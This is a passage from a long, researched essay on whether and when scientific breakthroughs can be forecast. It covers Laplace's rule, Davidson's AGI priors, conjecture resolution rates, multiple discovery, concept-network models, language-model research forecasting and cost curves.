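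Kuhn distinguished cases like this from the discovery of oxygen. His examples are the elements missing from the periodic table, radio waves and the neutrino, which theory had predicted, so their discoverers knew from the start what to look for. Famous mathematical conjectures are similar, because mathematicians know what a proof has to establish before anyone finds one.

X-rays are a harder case for Kuhn, since no theory had predicted them. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed an unexplained glow in his laboratory in November 1895 and submitted a paper on 28 December. Newspapers reported it in the first days of January, and within weeks doctors were using X-rays to look for bullets and broken bones. Physicists did not settle what the rays were until 1912 or later. They could recognise the discovery before then because many laboratories already had the equipment to repeat it, and anyone could understand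 a photograph of the bones in a living hand.

In 1890, before Röntgen discovered X-rays, a Philadelphia physicist named Arthur Goodspeed made an X-ray picture by accident. He couldn't explain it and put it away. He realised what it was only when he read about Röntgen's work six years later.

Quick recognition therefore seems to depend on whether people can already test the result or use it. Chemists could check gallium against Mendeleev's description, and doctors could use X-rays to find bullets in patients. Hummers and Offeman's recipe drew little attention until researchers became interested in graphene. In 2017, people could test the transformer on translation, but not on uses that nobody had yet developed.

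These cases count against the claim that fields usually fail to recognise an insight when it arrives, but they are much weaker evidence that people can predict one. Mendeleev used his table to predict gallium's properties well, but not when it would be discovered. In October 1895, no physicist had any reason to expect the discovery of X-rays before the end of the year.

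## How to estimate a date without knowing the insight

A forecaster can estimate the date of a discovery she cannot describe, as Tarjan did for P versus NP. This is the reverse of what Mendeleev did when he described gallium without predicting when it would be found. The estimate requires a hazard rate, which is the chance that somebody makes the discovery in the next year, given that nobody has made it yet.

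The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an open problem has the same chance of being solved each year. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability that the problem is still open after t years is 0.99^t. The chance of a solution is then about 10 percent within ten years and 50 percent within 69 years, and the average wait is 100 years. If a forecaster knows the rate, past years of failure don't change her estimate of the remaining wait. In practice nobody knows the rate, so she has to estimate it from how long the problem has been open, how long similar problems stayed open, or both.

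### Laplace's rule

Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event when we know almost nothing except how often it has happened. His example was someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. To apply the rule to an unsolved problem, a forecaster treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Zabell (1989) derives that after s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This equals the proportion of successes after adding one success and one failure to the record.

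An unsolved problem has no successes, so the rest is multiplication:

1. After n years of failure, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2).
2. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on.
3. In the product of m such fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
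4. The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

For a problem that has been open for 70 years, the chance of a solution within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent. The median further wait is 71 years, one year longer than the problem has already been open. The mean is infinite because the rule allows for the yearly chance being extremely small.

Laplace's rule does badly when a problem is new, giving a solution a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance in the first ten, which is absurdly high for any ambitious research project. It also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67 percent chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats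 it as ten one-year trials and gets 52 percent.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer whatever unit of time is used. After T years without success, the chance of no success in the next t years is T/(T + t). If a problem has gone unsolved for 70 years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 12.5 percent, almost the same as the earlier estimate. They warn that their version is still too optimistic when people have good reason to expect a long wait and have been watching for only a short time. For example, someone who sees a building that has stood for a month shouldn't conclude that it will probably stand for only about another month.

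### Davidson's forecast of AGI

The most elaborate attempt to repair Laplace's rule is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), which is about AGI. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability the person should give, at the start of the 2020s, to AGI by the end of 2036. After 64 years without AGI, the unrepaired rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20 percent, for the next 16 years.

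Davidson's main change is to replace the 50 percent chance of success in the first year with something more believable, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

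He arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with several kinds of achievement. One comparison used a list of 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, how many transformative technologies could plausibly be expected from the projects under way in 2020, and how long mathematical conjectures remain open. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 8.9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

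The start date matters most when the first-trial probability is high. At 1/100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result from 8.9 to 12 percent, because it leaves out 44 years of failure. At 1/1000, the change makes hardly any difference. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would lower the chance to about 0.2 percent. But Davidson argues that a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technological progress than a year today. If each year counts in proportion to economic growth, the period before 1956 amounts to only about 220 modern years, and the chance at 1/100 is 4 percent.

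A trial also doesn't have to be a year. Davidson tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, and each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system so far. He expected both to grow quickly, which packs more trials into the years before 2036. His chances of AGI by 2036 were:

| One trial | Central choices | High first-trial probability | High first-trial probability, starting in 2000 |
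|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He made it in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and deliberately left out a great deal of evidence that current forecasts of AGI use. He considered this omission a weakness, since the method ignores how capable AI systems already are.

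One of his results, which doesn't depend on the date, is that long failure is weak evidence against success for anyone who expected a long wait. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who in 2021 gave AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036 could not justify that estimate by citing decades of failure. She must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

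### When several insights are missing

Many problems need several insights rather than one, and researchers can look for each insight only after they have found the one before. If each insight has a constant hazard rate and a mean wait of w years, the mean total wait for k insights is kw years.

The spread grows more slowly. Standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the mean, and for a single wait with a constant hazard rate it equals the mean, w. Its square, the variance, is w². The variances of independent waits add, so the total of k waits has a variance of kw² and a standard deviation of w√k.

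| Insights needed | Mean wait for each | Mean total | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 1 to 23 years |
| 4 | 10 years | 40 years | 20 years | 17 to 67 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 40 years | 10 years | 28 to 53 years |
| 1 | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 4 to 92 years |

The last three rows have the same mean, but a forecaster can date the end of sixteen small steps much more precisely than that of one large one. Some of the sixteen will take longer than expected and others less, so the differences partly cancel, which can't happen with a single insight. The single insight has a 22 percent chance of arriving in the first ten years, compared with about 2 percent for all four insights averaging ten years each. This is one reason people can schedule a telescope better than a proof, even if they can't say how long any one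 part of the telescope will take.

The cancelling works only if the waits are independent. If the forecaster has misjudged how fast the whole field works, and each of the sixteen steps really takes five years on average, she will expect 40 years when the true mean is 80.

The forecaster also has to know how many insights are needed, and according to premise 3 of the argument, researchers seldom do. Suppose each insight takes ten years on average and the number needed is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 16. The mean total is then 70 years. The variance is 4,900, of which 700 comes from random variation in the individual waits and 4,200, or six-sevenths, comes from not knowing the number needed. The standard deviation is therefore 70 years, which equals the mean, as it would for a single insight.

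Failure is then evidence, once again, that the problem is harder. If 40 years pass without a solution, and she can't tell which insights researchers have already found, the probability that the problem needs sixteen insights rises from 33 to about 69 percent.

Davidson tried similar models for AGI. When he assumed that AGI requires two independent achievements, in any order, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and with a hundred achievements it rose to 6.9 percent. It rose because he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, so requiring more achievements lowered the chance in the early decades and raised it later. His models also assumed nothing about how many achievements were still missing in 2020, which left open the possibility that only one was. Someone who knew that several were missing would have to lower the estimate. The simple model therefore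 does about as well as the complicated one only when the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best records of similar problems, because we usually know when a conjecture was posed and, if it has been resolved, when that happened. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study by the research group AI Impacts, which listed notable conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and checked in 2020 which ones mathematicians had resolved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved each year, or 1 in 170, which is the figure Davidson used.

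The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method, to include conjectures that were still open. For each age, it takes the conjectures that lasted that long and finds what share of them were solved soon afterwards. A conjecture that has been open for 80 years counts as open at every age up to 80 and then leaves the calculation. The *New Scientist* forecast that gave P versus NP even odds of being solved by 2024 was based on 18 solved problems and made no correction for open ones, so it left out the long waits that hadn't ended yet.

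Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to improve on that forecast with 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. They could not reject a constant proof rate of 1 percent a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. Their list also came from Wikipedia, so the two studies are not independent.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent. They write that they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1 percent a year over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024 also gives 41 percent. The problem was still unsolved in 2012, after 41 of those years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11 percent. If they calculated their figure this way, it is the chance as of 1971, when the problem was new.

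Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. Hard problems become famous because they last, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures that were resolved within a few years or decades are missing, which would make waits look too long. People may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually proved it, which would make waits look too short. Nobody has measured either bias.

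A fairer test would choose the list of conjectures first, then wait to see how many are solved. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023) does this with 206 open conjectures. Based on the age of each one, Laplace's rule implies that mathematicians will solve 6 to 16 of them in three years, 11 to 24 in five, and 23 to 40 in ten, each with 90 percent confidence. These ranges treat the conjectures as independent, but a new technique can settle several at once. A count outside the range might therefore mean that the rule is wrong or only that the period was unusual.

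### The chance of something new

A forecaster may also want to know whether a solution will need a technique that nobody has used before. Gasarch's respondents disagreed about this. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a way to estimate the probability. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

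Suppose a historian sorts 20 solved problems by the main technique in each solution. One technique solved eight problems, another solved five, a third solved three, and four others solved one each. The estimate is 4/20, or 20 percent.

This works because each of the 20 solutions can be treated in turn as the new one and compared with the other 19. For 16 of them, the technique also appears among the others. The remaining four use techniques that occur only once, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. The historian has estimated how often a new technique turns up without predicting what it will be.

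The estimate depends on how finely she distinguishes techniques. If she treats every proof as using its own technique, the estimate is 100 percent, and if she calls them all "reasoning", it is zero. She also assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, but open problems may be different. Mathematicians have already tried the familiar techniques on them, so these problems probably need new ones more than 20 percent of the time.

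### Which cases are comparable

Every estimate above requires the forecaster to choose a group of past cases, and her feelings about the problem can easily influence the choice. A pessimist may compare AGI with perpetual motion, while an optimist may compare it with the aeroplane. Davidson's groups supported first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50, which give a chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5 to 12 percent.

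For P versus NP, which was about 55 years old in 2026, the methods give these chances of a solution within the following ten years:

- The half-life that AI Impacts found gives 6 percent.
- Hisano and Sornette's rate gives 10 percent.
- Laplace's rule gives 15 percent.
- Tarjan's half-life of 25 to 50 years gives between 13 and 24 percent.

The highest figure is four times the lowest. That range is too wide for betting at fixed odds, but it still excludes many estimates. Anyone who is 80 percent sure of a solution within ten years, or 99.9 percent sure that there won't be one, needs evidence that these methods don't provide. An expert's feeling that a solution is near or far is usually too weak to justify that confidence.

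Davidson recommends using several comparisons and weighting them by relevance. The weights are still judgements, but if a forecaster writes them down, other people can try different ones and see how the estimate changes.

### When the amount of research changes

A calendar year is a poor unit of effort if a thousand people work on a problem now and ten did fifty years ago. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, roughly in step with the world's population. They concluded that this growth largely hides how long conjectures would stay open if the number of mathematicians were constant.

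If the effort spent on the problem that has been open for 70 years has grown by 4 percent a year and continues to do so, the next ten years will contain about half as much work as the previous 70 combined. If each year of a researcher's work also has the same chance of success, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives about a 34 percent chance of a solution within ten years when applied to work, compared with 12.5 percent when applied to time.

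But later work may achieve less, because the easy ideas are gone. Davidson therefore prefers to treat each 1 percent increase in total work as one trial. If total work grows by a steady percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, and the estimate returns to about 12 percent. The forecast depends heavily on whether a year of one researcher's work achieves as much today as it did when the field was small, which we can't tell from the age of the problem.

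Sudden changes are worse, and mathematics has just had one. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, many of which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved in the twenty months to August 2025, though some of those changes only recorded rediscovered old solutions. At that pace, about 33 more would have changed in the next six months. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (February 2026) reported that AI tools had helped to solve around 100, at first by finding solutions to similar problems in the literature. By August 2026, the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

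AI also answered more famous questions that year. In May, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In July, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 and concerns when certain functions can be reversed. The model found a counterexample in three dimensions, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that the conjecture could still be true in lower dimensions. At the start of 2026, Laplace's rule gave each conjecture about a 1 percent chance of being resolved that year.

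Two such events don't refute the rule, since there are hundreds of famous conjectures and some must be resolved in unlikely years. But AI models helped resolve both, so a forecaster who treated them as independent would have given far too low a probability to seeing both in the same year.

Counting attempts instead of years doesn't fully solve the problem. Quanta Magazine reports that one of Google DeepMind's AI agents solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A second run of the same agent would probably not solve another 2.5 percent of the rest, because it would tend to fail on the same problems. People can also make fewer attempts. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that he had stopped trying now that AI solves them.

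### Outcomes that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors reject probabilities of this kind altogether. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, a supplement to their article on the economy, sets out the argument. Before tossing a coin, we can list the possible results and give each a probability. Nobody can list all the future uses of existing things, so there is no list of possible innovations to assign probabilities to.

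Their example is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. Some early fish had lungs that helped their gills supply oxygen. The air in the lungs also happened to affect how well the fish floated, and the lungs later evolved into swim bladders. A biologist can explain this afterwards, but nobody could have listed in advance every use that every organ might evolve to have. In the same way, people who develop new products find uses for old ones that the original makers never considered.

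This is a strong objection to content forecasts, and MacIntyre drew much the same conclusion from his wheel example. A date forecast needs a far shorter list. "Someone solves P versus NP by 2050" and "nobody solves P versus NP by 2050" cover every possibility, however strange the solution turns out to be. The forecaster only has to decide beforehand what counts as a solution, including whether a proof that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question would count. The Good–Turing estimate similarly shortens the list by grouping everything unforeseen under "a kind never seen before".

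The reply fails for problems that nobody can state yet. A biologist watching the first fish with lungs could not have asked when the swim bladder would appear, because she would not have had the idea of a swim bladder. AGI is a partly stated problem, since people can name it but define it in different ways.

Listing two outcomes also doesn't give their probabilities. A forecaster can estimate a coin's probabilities from its symmetry or from a record of earlier tosses, but "solved" and "not solved" have no symmetry, so she needs a record. Kauffman and his co-authors could therefore fall back on the more modest objection that the rate at which people solve problems depends on inventions nobody can list. The AI models of 2026 are one such invention. Someone who used the conjecture data in 2012 could list every outcome for the Jacobian conjecture, but her hazard rate came from centuries in which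 only people worked on such problems.

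## How far outside evidence anticipates discoveries

A forecaster who relies on hazard rates looks only at how long problems last, and might do better by also looking at developments in the field. In 1901, someone with no idea how to steer an aeroplane could have noticed that motors were getting lighter and that several people were building gliders. If discoveries come when a field is ready for them, even people who could not make a discovery themselves might be able to tell from such signs that it is near.

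### Discoveries that several people made

In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions depend on the knowledge and tools a culture already has, as well as the talent of inventors.

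The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases and argued in 1961 that discoveries become practically inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough scientists are working on the problem. He thought that many discoveries with a single known author were really multiple, since scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them often drop the work without publishing it. (This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because a discovery with only one discoverer no longer counts against it.)

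Multiple discovery is good evidence that no single person was indispensable. If Darwin had died in 1857, biologists would probably have learned of natural selection from Wallace soon afterwards. Multiple discovery is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the discovery. In 1856 the geologist Charles Lyell urged Darwin to publish before someone else did, partly because of a paper Wallace had written the year before. But Lyell knew what Wallace was approaching because Darwin had just explained his theory to him.

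Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out discoveries that a field was ready for but nobody made. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's cases with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three men in 61, which is close to Merton's 179 pairs and 51 triples. The same calculation leaves 368 apples untouched. Merton's pattern is therefore roughly what we would expect even if fields regularly missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

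Critics also object that many of the listed pairs are different discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas credit oxygen to both Scheele and Priestley, although Priestley thought he had found air with less phlogiston. In 1959 Kuhn examined twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy at about the same time. He found that they had proposed different parts of the later theory and that hardly any two had said the same thing.

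The number of multiple discoveries therefore depends on how broadly the historian describes them. Almost any discovery counts as multiple under a description as broad as "someone explained burning", but adding detail reduces the number until almost none do. Calculus is still a fairly good example of a multiple discovery, since Newton and Leibniz could solve many of the same problems, though their notations and justifications differed.

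### Counting multiple discoveries with citations

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to avoid searching for cases by hand. They used a score called the D-index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. For any paper, count three groups of later papers:

- i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
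- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The score is then

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

If i is 120, j is 20 and k is 60, the score is 100/200, or 0.5. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88. Its most-cited reference is a paper in which Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed a triple helix. Scientists had little reason to cite that structure once they had the correct one.

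Li, Lin and Wu selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, assuming that each had replaced that earlier work. A few references had many such successors, more than the chance collisions Price described would produce, and the older hand-made lists showed the same pattern. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and that Merton was right to call them inevitable.

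However, their measure detects breakthroughs poorly. The transformer paper scores only 0.03, although it was among the ten most recommended in a survey of scientists they used. A sample of 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers averages 0.1, so the cut-off of 0.2 would exclude a paper with the average score.

Two papers that replace the same reference may also have little else in common. In support of their method, Li, Lin and Wu report that high-scoring papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for fields drawn at random. But scientists mostly cite their own field, so the useful comparison would be with ordinary papers.

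The individual cases are mixed too. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical question. Their proofs answered a different question from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, so they didn't replace those theorems, although the method implies that they did. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling appear as independent discoverers of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements.

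Even with a perfect measure, the study would start from successes, so it could not show how often a field that seems ready fails to produce anything. The evidence on multiple discovery supports forecasting that a problem will be solved if many people can state it and are trying to solve it. It is little help in predicting when the solution will come, since nobody can calculate a paper's D-index until years after the paper appears.

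### Networks of concepts

Other researchers look for signs of future work in the published literature. They draw a network in which each node is a concept and a link joins two concepts that appear together in papers. They then train a model on which unlinked pairs became linked in past years, and use it to rank today's unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked.

Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, did this for quantum computing:

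1. They took papers from 1990 to 2023 from OpenAlex, an open database that tags each paper with concepts from a fixed list.
2. For each year they linked two concepts if enough papers mentioned both. The minimum rose from two papers in the early 1990s to seven in 2023.
3. They described each pair by 59 features, such as how many neighbours the two concepts share.
4. One model estimated whether the pair would be linked one to five years later, and another estimated how many papers would then mention both.

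One of the most useful features, the Adamic–Adar index, gives more weight to shared neighbours that have few links. A shared neighbour with n links adds 1/log n to the score, so one with 5 links counts almost four times as much as one with 500. Two concepts that both appear with an obscure technique are more likely to appear together later than two that both appear with "computer".

The model's AUC was at least 0.95, even five years ahead. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair that will be linked above a randomly chosen pair that won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scores were almost the same for robotics, advanced materials and brain implants.

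A model with a high AUC can still produce a long list of false leads. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible pairs will become linked. A model with an AUC of 0.95 might correctly flag 88 percent of those and wrongly flag 12 percent of the rest. It would flag about 120,000 pairs, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would become linked.

The forecasts of link strength are harder to judge. In the main test, more than 85 percent of the one-year forecasts came within 10 percent of the true figure. In the comparison of four fields, which tested the models only on 2022 and 2023, between 8 and 16 percent did. Maillart and colleagues don't explain the gap. The main test used a sample drawn from many years, so the model may have learned from other years of the same pairs, which would make the task easier.

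At longer horizons, the best predictor of a link was that it already existed, so the model was partly forecasting that researchers would keep combining what they already combined. Maillart and colleagues say they forecast possible precursors of breakthroughs, not breakthroughs themselves, and they leave it to later work to test whether the predicted links lead to important papers.

The model predicts only links between existing nodes, so it cannot predict a concept that nobody has yet, which would be a new node. It could not have predicted MacIntyre's wheel, though it might have linked sledges with rolling logs. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* raises a similar problem for forecasts that use only concepts mentioned at least nine times, since they favour established topics and may miss emerging concepts.

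Concept networks can therefore help forecast which known ideas researchers will combine, but not what they will discover by combining them.

### The papers that models do not expect

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found that important work often departs from the usual patterns, which makes forecasts of this kind less useful. They studied almost 20 million biomedical articles, about 540,000 physics articles and 6.5 million patents. Their model predicted each year's new combinations from how close the elements had been in earlier work and how often people had used them. For biomedical keywords it had an AUC of 0.98, so most research was quite predictable in this sense.

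They then measured how improbable each published paper was under the model, separately for its keywords, which describe its content, and for the journals it cited, which show the fields it drew on. Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be in the top tenth by citations, and those with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were very surprising on both counts reached the top tenth, about five times the rate for a random paper.

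One of these papers described a family of fluorescent dyes that bind to calcium, and scientists have cited it more than 16,000 times. The papers with the most surprising authorship, in which researchers from one field published for readers in a distant one, were also 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to reach the top tenth. Those readers would have had little reason to watch the researchers beforehand.

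These results count against using concept networks to find breakthroughs, because the most important papers are disproportionately those that such models rank low. Reversing the ranking wouldn't solve this, because nearly all improbable combinations are useless, and Shi and Evans studied only those that appeared in a published paper or a patent. A forecaster could use their result to estimate how often unusual papers succeed, which could help with a rate forecast, but not to predict which ones will.

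Predictable work can be important too. Nobel Prize-winning papers combined unusual keywords but cited a more ordinary mix of journals than the average paper. Some surprising papers, like the one describing the crystallographers' program, are cited because they are useful. The paper describing a famous program for searching protein and DNA databases drew on an unusual mix of fields, but its keywords were more conventional than those of 85 percent of papers.

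*Destructive Creation, Creative Destruction, and the Paradox of Innovation Science* (Cao, Chen and Evans, 2022) argues more generally that once people can predict innovation and make it routine, it stops being a source of novelty. That claim is partly a matter of definition, like the claim that an invention somebody foresaw was not radically new. Chemists still learned something from the discovery of gallium, although Mendeleev had predicted the element.

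### Choosing the right result

Language models can process far more papers than any person can read, so they might detect signs that experts miss. Most tests of this have a model choose among possible results.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could tell which of two ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety rules, had done better in experiments. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. It chose correctly 77 percent of the time, while models without this extra training did about as well as chance.

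Twenty-five researchers then judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4 percent). The sample is small, and random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4 percent of the time. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the model got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time. The model's 77 percent score is much stronger evidence that it had learned something, but there is no human score to compare it with.

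*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models trained for this task can match or beat the leading general models. Both results suggest that the success of AI methods follows some patterns that experts don't fully use.

Some tests are easier than they sound. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier neuroscience study in which a model saw two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. Even a small trained model was right more than 80 percent of the time. But both versions contained the background, the method and a result, so somebody had already asked the question and suggested an answer.

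*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required an explanation or a number. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 percent right without searching the web. Experts in the relevant specialities got about 20 percent right.

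Those scores are even lower than they look. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice, with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would give a score of roughly 10 to 13 percent if each had one right answer. Accuracy generally fell when the models had to write an explanation, and fell again when they had to give a number. (Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may be out of date.)

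The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5 percent of the time on results they rated as impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated as most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave.

This is the best evidence here that experts have some sense of what they can predict. They were right 20 percent of the time overall, which is odds of 1 to 4. On the questions they rated most feasible, their odds were 4 to 1, or 16 times higher. The argument about breakthroughs would lead us to expect a ratio near one. But the experts were judging experiments that somebody had already designed, with methods they understood. If their accuracy never fell below 5 percent, at most a fifth of the questions can have been among those they rated most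 feasible.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models' skill at reasoning about science did not reliably carry over to predicting it.

### Producing the idea

Choosing between two stated ideas is much easier than thinking of one. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the harder task. For each of 52 machine learning topics, a model proposed five ideas based on material from papers up to a certain month. Another model then checked whether papers from roughly the next three months had carried out those ideas, scoring the match in problem, method and detail.

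When GPT-4.1 worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper 76 percent of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 95 percent, but its ideas were also broader. Broad ideas are easier to match, which is an example of Rescher's trade-off between detail and security. The forecasts also had an average of 313 later papers to match, and only one of the five had to succeed. Li, Tang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the smaller model's lead came from vagueness, and they warn that the scores don't show that the models precisely anticipated new discoveries.

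One of their examples shows that a forecast can be right about a topic and still miss the new idea. A model predicted an automated search that would use planned tactics over several turns of conversation to get past a language model's safety rules. The judge accepted one later paper as a match because its system chose among seven known attacks. The judge rejected another paper on the same problem because its system discovered its own strategies from scratch, an idea the forecast had left out.

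*PreScience* (2026), a set of seven forecasting tasks built from 98,000 AI-related papers, includes a stricter test in which a model's proposal must match one particular abstract. Such a test may reject a good idea that somebody else publishes the following year, but a looser test may accept an idea with almost no content. Neither can easily distinguish an insight from an obvious next step, since most papers contain only obvious next steps.

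Language models can therefore make two modest kinds of content forecast. They can predict results with some skill once somebody has described the experiment, and they can name broad directions that a busy field will soon take. None of these tests shows a model stating an idea that a field lacked and needed.

### Costs that fall steadily

The most successful forecasts of technology ignore individual ideas. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and sources of energy. They forecast costs using only data up to a past year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

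The best formula was Wright's law, which states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow by a steady percentage each year. Forecast errors grew more than proportionally with the forecast horizon.

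Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are independent, a forecaster who estimates the trend from m years of data and looks τ years ahead has an expected squared error of about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it becomes the larger one once the horizon is longer than the record. If K is 10 percent and the record covers ten years, the typical error is a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.6 after ten and 2.2 after twenty.

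They tested a version of this formula on the history of 53 technologies, and the actual forecast errors were spread much as it predicted. A forecaster can therefore know roughly how far to trust a cost forecast, but not a forecast about P versus NP, because a single problem provides only one outcome.

A total can be more predictable than its parts because successes and failures partly cancel, as with the sixteen small insights that were easier to date than one large one. Suppose a hundred independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of cutting a product's cost by 1 percent. About 10 will succeed, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16, so a forecaster can be almost certain that the cost will fall by roughly 10 percent without knowing which projects will work. A single project with an even chance of cutting the cost by 20 percent has the same average reduction, but the cost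 will fall either by 20 percent or not at all.

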